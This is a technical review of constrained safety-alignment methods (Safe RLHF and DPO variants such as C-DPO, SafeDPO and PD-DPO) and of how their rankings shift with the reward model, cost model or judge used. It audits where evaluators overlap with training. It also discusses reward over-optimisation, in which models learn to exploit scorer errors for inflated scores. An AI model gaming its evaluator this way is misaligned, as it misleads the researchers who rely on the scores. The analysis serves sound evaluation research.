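# How safe-alignment method rankings depend on the reward model, cost model and judge

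## The methods compared and the models that score them

Safety alignment is the part of a language model's training in which developers try to make the model useful while keeping it from giving harmful answers. These aims conflict because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, while one trained only to please its user will give full instructions for whatever the user wants to do.

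*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring answers with two models (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). A reward model trained on human comparisons scores helpfulness, and a cost model trained on human judgments of harm scores harm. Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. This procedure takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, and from 2024 on several groups published replacements based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. These groups often claim that their constrained DPO variants match or beat Safe RLHF.

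Comparing safe-alignment methods requires an evaluator, meaning anything that scores or compares answers, such as a reward or cost model, another language model acting as judge, a safety classifier, or a human rater. A constrained DPO variant that beats Safe RLHF under one evaluator may not beat it when another scores the same answers. Some evaluators also serve as training signals, so the result depends partly on what each method optimises and where its training signals for helpfulness and harm come from.

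### The constrained objective

Nearly all the methods start from the same problem. Let x be a prompt drawn from a collection D and y an answer. Let π be the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers (a "policy"). The task is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le C$$

where r is the reward, c the cost and C the cost limit. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over prompts and over the answers that π itself gives. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved away from it, and β sets the price of moving.

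The standard way to solve a problem of this kind is to fold the limit into the objective. That gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - C)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The aim is to find the policy that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes this maximum. The multiplier λ sets how many points of reward training will give up to remove one point of cost. At the right λ, the unconstrained problem has the same solution as the constrained one, provided that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. A model that refuses anything doubtful usually does.

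The limit applies to the average cost across answers. Dai and colleagues began with a stricter condition, that every answer have a cost of zero or less, but relaxed it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. An answer with cost +10 and one with cost −10 average to zero, so a model can satisfy the relaxed constraint and still give many unsafe answers. Most of these methods therefore control a different quantity from the harmless ratio, which is the share of answers that an evaluator counts as safe.

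### From human labels to reward and cost

Nobody can observe r and c, so researchers have to estimate both from people's judgments. In this line of work, those judgments mostly come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset released by the PKU-Alignment group at Peking University.

Crowdworkers first labelled each question and its answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer passed as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. They then compared two answers to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that lays out a plan is ranked higher for helpfulness, and the refusal is ranked higher for harmlessness. So "helpful" in these data means something like "does what the user asked", even when the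 request is terrible, and an evaluator with a more ordinary notion of help may well disagree with the helpfulness rankings.

PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, the version of the dataset that later papers use most, has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt, two answers, a safe or unsafe label for each answer, and labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings through the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that people prefer one answer to another to be σ of the difference between their scores, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

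$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves it unchanged, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own.

A cost limit needs a zero that does mean something. Dai and colleagues therefore gave the cost model a loss with extra terms. Here $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer of the pair, and s is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe:

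$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first term is Bradley-Terry again. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if each answer were also compared with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. When Dai and colleagues trained a harm model on the comparisons alone, its predictions matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss on balanced data. The zero point therefore comes from the labels, and it reflects what these particular annotators counted as unsafe under these 14 categories.

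### PPO-Lagrangian and the three Beaver rounds

Safe RLHF trains with PPO-Lagrangian, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model.

In each pass, the current model first writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model and the cost model each give a finished answer one score, which the algorithm assigns to the answer's last token. Every token also receives a penalty for drifting from the reference model, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the current model's probability for that token and the reference model's. Dai and colleagues subtract this penalty from the reward and add it to the cost. The algorithm then uses the results to estimate advantages, which measure how much better or worse than expected each token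 turned out, separately for reward and for cost.

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a high combined advantage, which is the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, all divided by 1 + λ. Clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than 10% from its value before the update. An extra loss term continues ordinary next-token training on an instruction dataset.

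Last comes λ. The rule is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where α is a step size and $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost minus the limit. If answers have been too harmful on average, λ goes up and the next pass penalises cost more heavily. If there is slack, λ comes down and reward gets more weight.

This recipe differs slightly from the standard Lagrangian. The penalty for drifting from the starting model appears in both the reward and the cost, so, ignoring clipping, dividing by 1 + λ leaves the penalty's weight at β but shrinks r − λc. A high λ therefore also keeps the model closer to its starting point. As a result, a DPO-style method run with the same nominal β and λ targets a slightly different policy from Safe RLHF.

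Dai and colleagues ran the cycle three times and called the resulting chat models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. They started from their reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on Stanford's Alpaca instructions, partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, and such pairs are informative. In each round they collected answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained a new reward model and a new cost model, and then ran PPO-Lagrangian. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke unsafe answers from the latest model and added prompts that had succeeded. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, so the later models had to be safe on average by a margin.

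The share of pairs in which both answers were unsafe fell from 13,687 of 31,335 in round one to 1,973 of 33,300 in round three. Besides the models for each round, the group trained a "unified" reward model and cost model for quick evaluation, using preference data from all three rounds. These scoring models and the three chat models make up the Beaver models.

### The same goal through DPO

DPO removes the reinforcement learning with a piece of algebra. For any fixed reward r, the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

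$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The normalising constant Z(x) sums over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* leaves

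$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is a loss one can minimise directly on stored pairs, with no reward model and no sampling.

The DPO derivation also holds with r − λc in place of r, but training then requires pairs ranked by r − λc. No one has such pairs, because annotators ranked helpfulness and harm separately. The constrained DPO variants differ mainly in how they work around the missing data and how they set λ.

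**C-DPO.** Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, generate the missing rankings with a trained reward model and a trained cost model. These models score both answers in every pair, a Bradley-Terry model with r − λc as the score picks a new winner, and DPO runs on the relabelled set. The algorithm then compares the average cost of the new model's answers with the limit to decide whether to raise or lower λ, and repeats the cycle with new labels. DPO no longer trains directly on human rankings, so any systematic error in the two scoring models carries over into the training labels.

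**SACPO and P-SACPO.** SACPO, introduced in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024), uses no scoring models in training. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the best policy for r − λc is the best policy for r alone, reweighted by exp(−λc/β). SACPO therefore runs DPO on the helpfulness rankings, then on the harmlessness rankings, with the first result as the reference model and β/λ in place of β in the second run. In theory the order of the two steps makes no difference. The procedure doesn't find λ, so Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values. P-SACPO shortens that search by training one model with λ deliberately too high, then averaging its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model in the proportion q to 1 − q. Such averaging has worked well for models trained from the same starting model,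 but no theorem guarantees that it produces the policy for an intermediate λ.

**MoCAN and PeCAN.** Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find λ before the final training run. They use a safety score g (higher is safer) and ask the trained model to beat the reference model's average safety by a margin b. With h for g minus that average minus b, the largest value that the Lagrangian can reach at a given λ has an explicit formula:

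$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\big((r + \lambda h)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

D is computed entirely from the reference model's own answers and their scores. With one safety constraint, D is a convex curve in a single variable, so finding its lowest point takes little compute. The model then needs only one ordinary training run on r + λh. The estimate probably becomes unreliable when λ is large compared with β, because a handful of answers then dominate the exponential average. MoCAN takes its scores from off-the-shelf reward and safety models. Huang and colleagues illustrated the curve using the Beaver-v1 cost model with its sign flipped. PeCAN uses human preference data and needs no pretrained scoring model.

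**SafeDPO.** *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) restores the strict condition that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. It treats the reward of an unsafe answer as minus infinity, so the ideal policy never gives one, and λ disappears from the problem. In practice, it edits the helpfulness pairs. A pair is kept unchanged if the preferred answer is safe, reversed if only the other answer is safe, and discarded if both are unsafe. On data like those of Safe RLHF's first round, this would remove about 44% of the pairs. A margin Δ, added to the loss only when a safe answer is paired with an unsafe one, pushes their probabilities further apart. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ leaves the ideal solution unchanged, though it affects finite training runs. SafeDPO uses the safe/unsafe labels but not the finer ranking of which answer is more harmful.

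**PD-DPO.** In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) first train a model, $\pi_r$, with plain DPO on the helpfulness rankings. By the algebra above, β log($\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$) equals the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. They then write the cost in terms of this reward and the policy in training, and fit the resulting expression to the harm rankings. In the basic version, λ is fixed at a value between 1 and 4. A second version, PD-DPO-adaLag, continues from the model trained with λ = 2 and updates λ using the unified Beaver cost model.

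PD-DPO is closer to SACPO than the two descriptions suggest. In the PD-DPO loss the reference model cancels out, and with $y_s$ for the safer answer and $y_u$ for the less safe one, what remains is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_r(y_s|x)} - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi(y_u|x)}{\pi_r(y_u|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the loss in SACPO's second step when that step uses DPO, but Du and colleagues report different scores for the two methods. Because the fixed-λ version has the same objective as that step, the gap has to come from the value of λ, the helpfulness model, the starting weights or other training settings.

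### What a comparison puts side by side

Most of these methods start from Alpaca-7B, but that name refers to models with different bases. Dai and colleagues built theirs on the first LLaMA. Kim and colleagues used a reproduction based on Llama 2 and fine-tuned it further on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K before their own training runs. Du and colleagues also describe their starting model as a Llama 2 derivative. Liu and colleagues built C-DPO on Llama-2-7B instead, but compared it with a Beaver model derived from Alpaca-7B. Some of the difference between two methods may therefore come from their base models.

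"Safe RLHF" also refers to different models in different papers. Liu and colleagues compared their method with Beaver-v1, the first-round model, while Du and colleagues used Beaver-v3, the third-round model, which had two more rounds of fresh human labels. Wins over these two models therefore aren't equivalent. Wachi and colleagues included all three rounds and noted that their own training data were comparable to v1's and poorer than v2's and v3's. Kim and colleagues trained a Safe RLHF model themselves.

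Reward models score each answer for helpfulness, and cost models score it for harm. The Beaver models are the ones used most often. A judge is a general language model, typically GPT-4 in this literature, that scores or compares answers according to a written prompt. A safety classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard labels an answer safe or unsafe under a written list of harms and does not measure helpfulness. Human raters read the answers and label or rank them, which is slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small.

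Researchers rank the methods on two axes, helpfulness and safety, whichever evaluator they use. One method clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on both axes and better on one. Often a method leads on only one, as C-DPO did when it earned a higher reward than Beaver-v1 but also a higher cost. Each method also has a setting that trades one axis against the other: λ or the cost limit in most of them, q in P-SACPO, and b in MoCAN and PeCAN. The balance at which a researcher ran a method is its operating point, and a different setting might have changed which of two methods ranked higher. In a reversal, by contrast, two methods change places because the evaluator changed while the answers stayed the same. This can happen on one axis and not the other, so each needs its own check.

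## Checking whether the evaluator took part in training

Before rescoring any answers, a researcher should check whether the evaluator overlaps with the methods being compared. There is overlap if the evaluator, its training data or a closely related model influenced how a method was trained or selected. This matters because every evaluator makes mistakes, and a model trained against one can learn to produce answers that it mistakenly scores too highly, while an unconnected model would benefit from those mistakes only by chance.

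The paths run from close to distant:

1. *Same model.* The evaluator itself supplied the training signal, either by scoring answers during reinforcement learning or by picking the winners in DPO pairs.
2. *Sibling model.* The signal came from a different model with much the same architecture, data and training recipe.
3. *Same labels.* The evaluator learned from the human labels that the method also trained on.
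4. *Selection.* Researchers used the evaluator's scores to choose λ, a checkpoint, a threshold or some other setting.
5. *Same prompts or rules.* The evaluator and the training data share only questions, or a written definition of harm.

This order ranks cases by how close the evaluator was to training, which doesn't always match how much they inflate results. Picking the best of fifty checkpoints by an evaluator's scores could easily inflate a result more than sharing a few thousand labels would.

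Each audit should cover one training run paired with one evaluator, because the same method can have different overlaps in different papers. For example, Kim and colleagues scored SafeDPO mainly with the unified Beaver models, while Du and colleagues trained their own copy from the published code and scored it with the first-round models. The audit should record what was used to score or label the training answers, to set λ and the other settings, and to choose the final model, as well as where the evaluator's own labels came from. If a paper omits any of these, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "no overlap".

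### Which models trained the Beavers

Dai and colleagues trained a new reward model and cost model in each round. They used the first pair to train Beaver-v1, the second to train Beaver-v2 and the third to train Beaver-v3.

The scorers that matter most in later papers are beaver-7b-v1.0-reward and beaver-7b-v1.0-cost (hereafter "the v1.0 models"). Their version number suggests they come from the first round, and Liu and colleagues state that Safe RLHF used them. It is reasonable to treat them as Beaver-v1's training signal, though anyone whose conclusion depends on this should confirm it with the PKU-Alignment group.

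The v1.0 models belong to the same family as the models used to train Beaver-v3, and they may be more closely linked to it than that. Dai and colleagues describe their procedure as iterative fine-tuning of the initial model. If each round started from the previous round's weights, Beaver-v3 retains some of the effects of training Beaver-v1 with the v1.0 models.

The unified reward and cost models draw on data from all three rounds in roughly equal proportions, so they share training data with all three pairs. Kim and colleagues call the unified models "independent" evaluators. They are more independent than the v1.0 models, but the same group built both from the same kind of labels.

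### The audit table

The table covers the reward and cost models only. GPT judges need separate treatment, which comes further down.

| Run | Training signal | Scored with | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1), in Liu and colleagues | First-round reward and cost models | v1.0 models | Same model |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v3), in Du and colleagues | Third-round reward and cost models | v1.0 models | Sibling |
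| Safe RLHF, trained by Kim and colleagues | Their own reward and cost models | v1.0 and unified models | Sibling, very close for v1.0 |
| C-DPO, in Liu and colleagues | Pairs relabelled by the v1.0 models | v1.0 models | Same model, and selection |
| SACPO, in Du and colleagues and Kim and colleagues | Human labels | v1.0 models; unified models | Same labels |
| PeCAN (λ = 3.2), in Du and colleagues | Human preference pairs, through auxiliary language models | v1.0 models | Same labels; selection possible |
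| SafeDPO, in Kim and colleagues | Human helpfulness rankings and safety labels | Unified and v1.0 models | Same labels; selection possible |
| PD-DPO with fixed λ, in Du and colleagues | Human rankings | v1.0 models | Same labels |
| PD-DPO-adaLag, in Du and colleagues | Human rankings, with λ set by the unified cost model | v1.0 models | Same labels; sibling sets λ; selection possible |

"Same labels" is partly an inference. Kim and colleagues say that the v1.0 reward model was trained on nearly the same data as the reward model in their own Safe RLHF run. Liu and colleagues say that the v1.0 models were trained on all of BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group with the same kinds of labels. The two accounts name different datasets, but in both the evaluator was trained on this group's annotations. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which SafeDPO and SACPO used for training, is about the size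 of the first round's data, so the unified models were probably trained on most of it.

Of all the constrained DPO variants, **C-DPO** has the closest overlap between training and evaluation. The v1.0 models scored both answers in each of 15,000 training pairs once, before training started. At every iteration, the algorithm picked the answer with the higher r − λc as the winner. Liu and colleagues did this to save computation, instead of drawing winners at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. To update λ, the algorithm then sampled 1,000 training prompts, generated four answers to each and averaged the v1.0 cost. At the end, it kept the model with the highest v1.0 reward among those whose v1.0 cost was under the limit. The final test used the same two scorers on 2,000 other prompts.

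Liu and colleagues present this as a way of making the comparison fair. They also relabelled the data for their plain DPO baseline with the v1.0 reward model, so that it too would train on labels from the model that scored it. If every method is trained to raise the same score, that score is a fair test of which method raises it most. It doesn't show which model gives better answers, because the methods may differ in how much of their gain comes from the scorer's mistakes.

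A weaker overlap may exist in the prompts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on "the entire" BeaverTails dataset and describe the scorers' training data in the same words. If "entire" includes the test split, both the model and the scorers had seen the test questions.

**PD-DPO-adaLag** shows how training and evaluation can come to overlap when researchers try to save money. As designed, the algorithm estimates the cost from human judgments of whether sampled answers are safe. Du and colleagues found this too expensive and used the unified cost model instead of annotators. The cost model influenced only λ, over 20 training steps, before the v1.0 models scored the result.

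The threshold is a bigger worry. Du and colleagues say they chose 1.495 for a good trade-off, and their accompanying table shows v1.0 scores on the test set for four thresholds. Those scores seem to have guided the choice, though the paper doesn't say so. Between 1.495 and 1.5, the average v1.0 reward rises by 5.7 points and the average cost by 1.5. A threshold change of 0.005 shouldn't have such a large effect, so much of the difference is probably noise between runs, and anyone who picks a setting from such a table is partly selecting for that noise.

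**SafeDPO** uses no scoring model in training, and its overlap with the evaluators comes mainly from the labels. Kim and colleagues also tried five values of the safety margin Δ and scored the results with the unified models and GPT-4. The same evaluators scored the main comparison, which used Δ = 10, but the paper doesn't explain how that value was chosen. For **PeCAN**, Du and colleagues used λ = 3.2 because it had done best in the paper by Huang and colleagues, so whatever evaluator that paper used influenced the choice.

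### How a score outruns quality

Suppose an evaluator's score is true quality plus an error, s = q + e. Choosing answers with a high s selects for high q, and also for high e. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average share of error in a score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e\,|\,s]}{s} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If quality varies four times as much as error, a fifth of any gain from selection is fake. In this simple picture the true quality still goes up whenever the score does. Experiments have found something worse.

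*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the measure of true quality because human evaluation would have cost too much. The gold model labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold model's scores.

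They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and, with enough optimisation, fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

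The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Past the peak, further training makes the answers worse even though the proxy scores them higher. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data did better.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty during PPO let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. Even so, Safe RLHF's use of a KL penalty is not evidence that its reward gains are real.

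The setup had a single reward and no cost constraint, and its gold standard was also a model. The results show that the effect exists and what shape it takes, but not how far past the peak a Beaver model is.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In 2024 Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at many values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with reference summaries. The win rate rose and then fell, as the gold score had, and the fall often began before training had gone through the data once.

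The explanation they favour is that a DPO loss constrains only how probable one stored answer is relative to another. Both can become less probable while the loss improves, and the lost probability may go to unranked answers outside the data. So a DPO-type method can over-optimise too, but it over-optimises its labels. If annotators favoured long answers, for example, the method learns that preference, and so does any reward model trained on the same labels. "Same labels" therefore belongs on the list of overlaps even though the evaluator played no part in training the method.

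### Which side gains

PPO generates new answers in every batch and trains the model directly on the evaluator's scores for them. If an odd phrasing earns an undeserved high reward, the model can produce it by chance and then learn to use it everywhere.

An offline method with the same overlap benefits much less from it. In C-DPO, the scoring models only decide which of two stored answers wins, so at any given λ each pair carries one bit of information from them, and no new answers enter the training pairs. In PD-DPO-adaLag, the cost model affects training only through one number, λ. Changing λ can move the trained model's operating point, but the model can't learn from it which answers the cost model misjudges.

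All else equal, then, overlap should favour Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues seem to report a case of this. Their Safe RLHF run led on reward and average cost under the v1.0 models, but not under the unified models or GPT judges. They attribute this to over-optimisation against near-copies of the training models. I think this is the most likely explanation, but the comparison isn't clean, because the unified models were also trained on two further rounds of data and GPT judges apply their own standard of helpfulness. A cleaner test would split one set of labels in half, train a reward model on each half, run PPO against one and score the result with both.

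Offline methods can also gain an advantage, because their training runs are short enough to try many settings and keep the best, while a baseline downloaded as a finished model gets only one try. Kim and colleagues report 1,388 seconds to train SafeDPO and about 35,200 seconds for Safe RLHF including its reward and cost models, so one Safe RLHF run takes about as long as 25 SafeDPO runs. If someone tried 25 equally good settings and kept the one with the best score, chance alone would put that score about two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise above the average. With five settings, as in the trial of Δ, it would be about 1.2 standard deviations above.

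The new method's training may also overlap more with the evaluator than the baseline's does. If Liu and colleagues had compared C-DPO with Beaver-v3 under the v1.0 models, they would have scored both methods with the models used to train C-DPO, while Beaver-v3 was trained with different models from the same family.

As a rough guide to the table, overlap with the evaluator is a poor explanation for a method's lead when that method overlaps less than its rival. When the leading method overlaps more, its lead needs confirmation from other evidence. When the two methods overlap equally, as C-DPO and Beaver-v1 do, the table can't show whether overlap explains the lead, because PPO and DPO use the same exposure so differently.

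### Siblings and related judges

Replacing the evaluator with a closely related model is of limited help. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models so that one might catch another's mistakes. Groups of models that were pretrained separately worked better than groups that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning, which suggests that reward models inherit many of their errors from a common base. Even the more varied groups missed some errors, because all their members made the same mistake on some kinds of bad answer. The v1.0 and unified models are closely related, so they probably share a fair part of their errors.

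A general language model used as a judge can also be linked to training if it or a related model wrote some of the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having several large models generate data, fine-tuning smaller student models on it, and then using the same large models as judges. The judges tended to favour their own students. The bias also appeared when the judge was a descendant of the generator or came from the same family, though it was weaker between more distant relatives. It was strong after ordinary fine-tuning on the generated text and much smaller after DPO.

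This applies to GPT-4 as a judge here. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers in Stanford's Alpaca data, and Alpaca-7B was trained on them by ordinary fine-tuning. Every method that starts from Alpaca-7B therefore starts from a model trained on outputs from GPT-4's family. The relation is distant, and its effect should mostly cancel out when both methods in a comparison start from Alpaca-7B. It cancels less well between Beaver-v1 and C-DPO, because C-DPO starts from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on BeaverTails.

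An evaluator's similarity to the model it scores may matter even when no training data passed between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes and found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. It also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, a judge from another company will be a less independent check than it used to be.

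The judge's instructions can also overlap with training. Kim and colleagues' GPT-4 prompt for harmlessness lists 14 kinds of harm, which follow the categories PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators used. Two more of their templates come from the papers by Dai and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. I'd call this the mildest overlap in the list, because it would be odd to test for a kind of harm that no method had been asked to avoid. But using a judge with these instructions can't show whether the 14 categories leave something out.

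### A worked example

Suppose training raises method A's true quality by 1.0 and method B's by 1.2, so B is better. Training also teaches A to exploit the evaluator's errors for another 0.8 points, while B gains only 0.1 this way. In practice, nobody can see these separate amounts.

The overlapping evaluator scores A at 1.8 and B at 1.3, so A appears clearly better. An evaluator with unrelated errors scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.2, which is the correct order. Neither method has learned to exploit its errors, and over many answers they favour neither method.

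An evaluator that shares half of the original's errors, as a sibling model might, gives A 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 and B 1.2 + 0.05 = 1.25, so A still wins. Someone who re-scored the answers with this evaluator would wrongly report that the result held up under a second model.

More generally, if the new evaluator shares a fraction ρ of the errors, A's lead over B is

$$(1.0 + 0.8\rho) - (1.2 + 0.1\rho) = 0.7\rho - 0.2$$

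B comes out ahead only when ρ is below 2/7, or about 29%, so the second evaluator must be free of more than 70% of the first one's errors to recover the true order. This threshold is specific to these made-up numbers, and a smaller difference in true quality would make it stricter.

In practice nobody knows ρ, but the size of the lead can be measured. Here it falls from 0.5 under the overlapping evaluator to 0.15 under its sibling, although the order stays the same. A lead that shrinks like this as the evaluators become less related to training is a warning even without a reversal. Comparing the leads requires a common scale because reward models score on different scales. One way is to divide each lead by the spread of that evaluator's scores.

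## Scoring with reward and cost models

Papers on constrained DPO often report one average reward and one average cost per method. Each average applies only to the scoring model version and prompts used to compute it. Methods with similar average costs can also differ greatly in how many of their answers are unsafe.

### Units, zero points and versions

In theory, under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher 95% of the time. In practice, the size of a point depends on how researchers trained the scoring model. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on the square of every score to both training losses, which pulls scores towards zero and shrinks the scale. They set the penalty's weight to 0 for the first-round models and 0.01 for the second- and third-round models.

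The plotted scores give a rough idea of how the scales differ. For the first-round models, both the reward and cost axes run from −20 to 20. For the unified models, the cost axis runs from −10 to 10 and the reward axis only from about −4 to 4. The plots show different answers, so they can't be used to convert scores exactly between the scales, but a two-point lead in reward is clearly much bigger on the unified scale.

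The multiplier λ depends on these units because it is measured in points of reward per point of cost. If a new cost model halves the spread of the costs and the rewards stay the same, λ has to double to produce the same policy. The same λ in two papers can therefore put quite different weight on avoiding harm.

A reward of zero has no particular meaning in the first-round models. In the later models, the penalty moves zero closer to the average training answer's score, but that score doesn't separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless draw a line at zero reward in their plots and interpret the spread of Beaver-v1's scores on both sides of it as a sign of moderate helpfulness.

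A cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe answers, but each cost model learned that border from its own set of labelled answers, so two versions can classify the same borderline answer differently. A later model's scores also span a narrower range, which makes a limit of −3 stricter on its scale than on the first-round scale.

Scores from two papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when both papers used the v1.0 models, because the prompts and sampling settings usually differ too. The Beaver scores for PD-DPO, discussed with the GPT-4 judge, are an example. Comparing methods from two papers requires generating answers from both methods on the same prompts and scoring them with the same model version. The useful numbers for comparing the result across evaluators are the share of prompts on which one method scores higher, its lead divided by the spread of scores and,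 for cost models, the share of answers that score above zero.

### The C-DPO experiment

Liu and colleagues' early claim that constrained DPO (C-DPO) beats Safe RLHF rests entirely on scores from reward and cost models. They drew 2,000 prompts at random from the BeaverTails test set and sampled five answers to each from every model, at temperature 1 and with at most 512 tokens. They scored the answers with the v1.0 reward and cost models, which had also labelled C-DPO's training pairs.

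| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on BeaverTails) | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| Plain DPO | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

The figures after the ± signs are probably standard deviations, not variances as the paper's text has it, because the scatter plots show costs spread widely on both sides of zero. The calculations below treat them as standard deviations.

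The cost limit was 0. During training, λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4. The model trained at λ = 0.4 has the highest reward of those whose average cost is under the limit. Liu and colleagues call it the optimal policy and conclude that C-DPO gets significantly higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same safety constraint. This is true on average, but the two models were not equally safe, because the cost of Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model, is far below the limit, while that of C-DPO at λ = 0.4 is just below it.

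Random variation in the sampled answers can't explain the leads in reward. Even if the five answers to each prompt were so alike that they counted as one, the difference between C-DPO at λ = 1 and Beaver-v1 would be 2.51 points, with a standard error of about 0.19. The evidence that the λ = 0.4 model meets the cost limit is weaker. Under the same cautious assumption, its average cost of −0.58 has a standard error of 0.37, so it is only about 1.5 standard errors below zero. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs, and Liu and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

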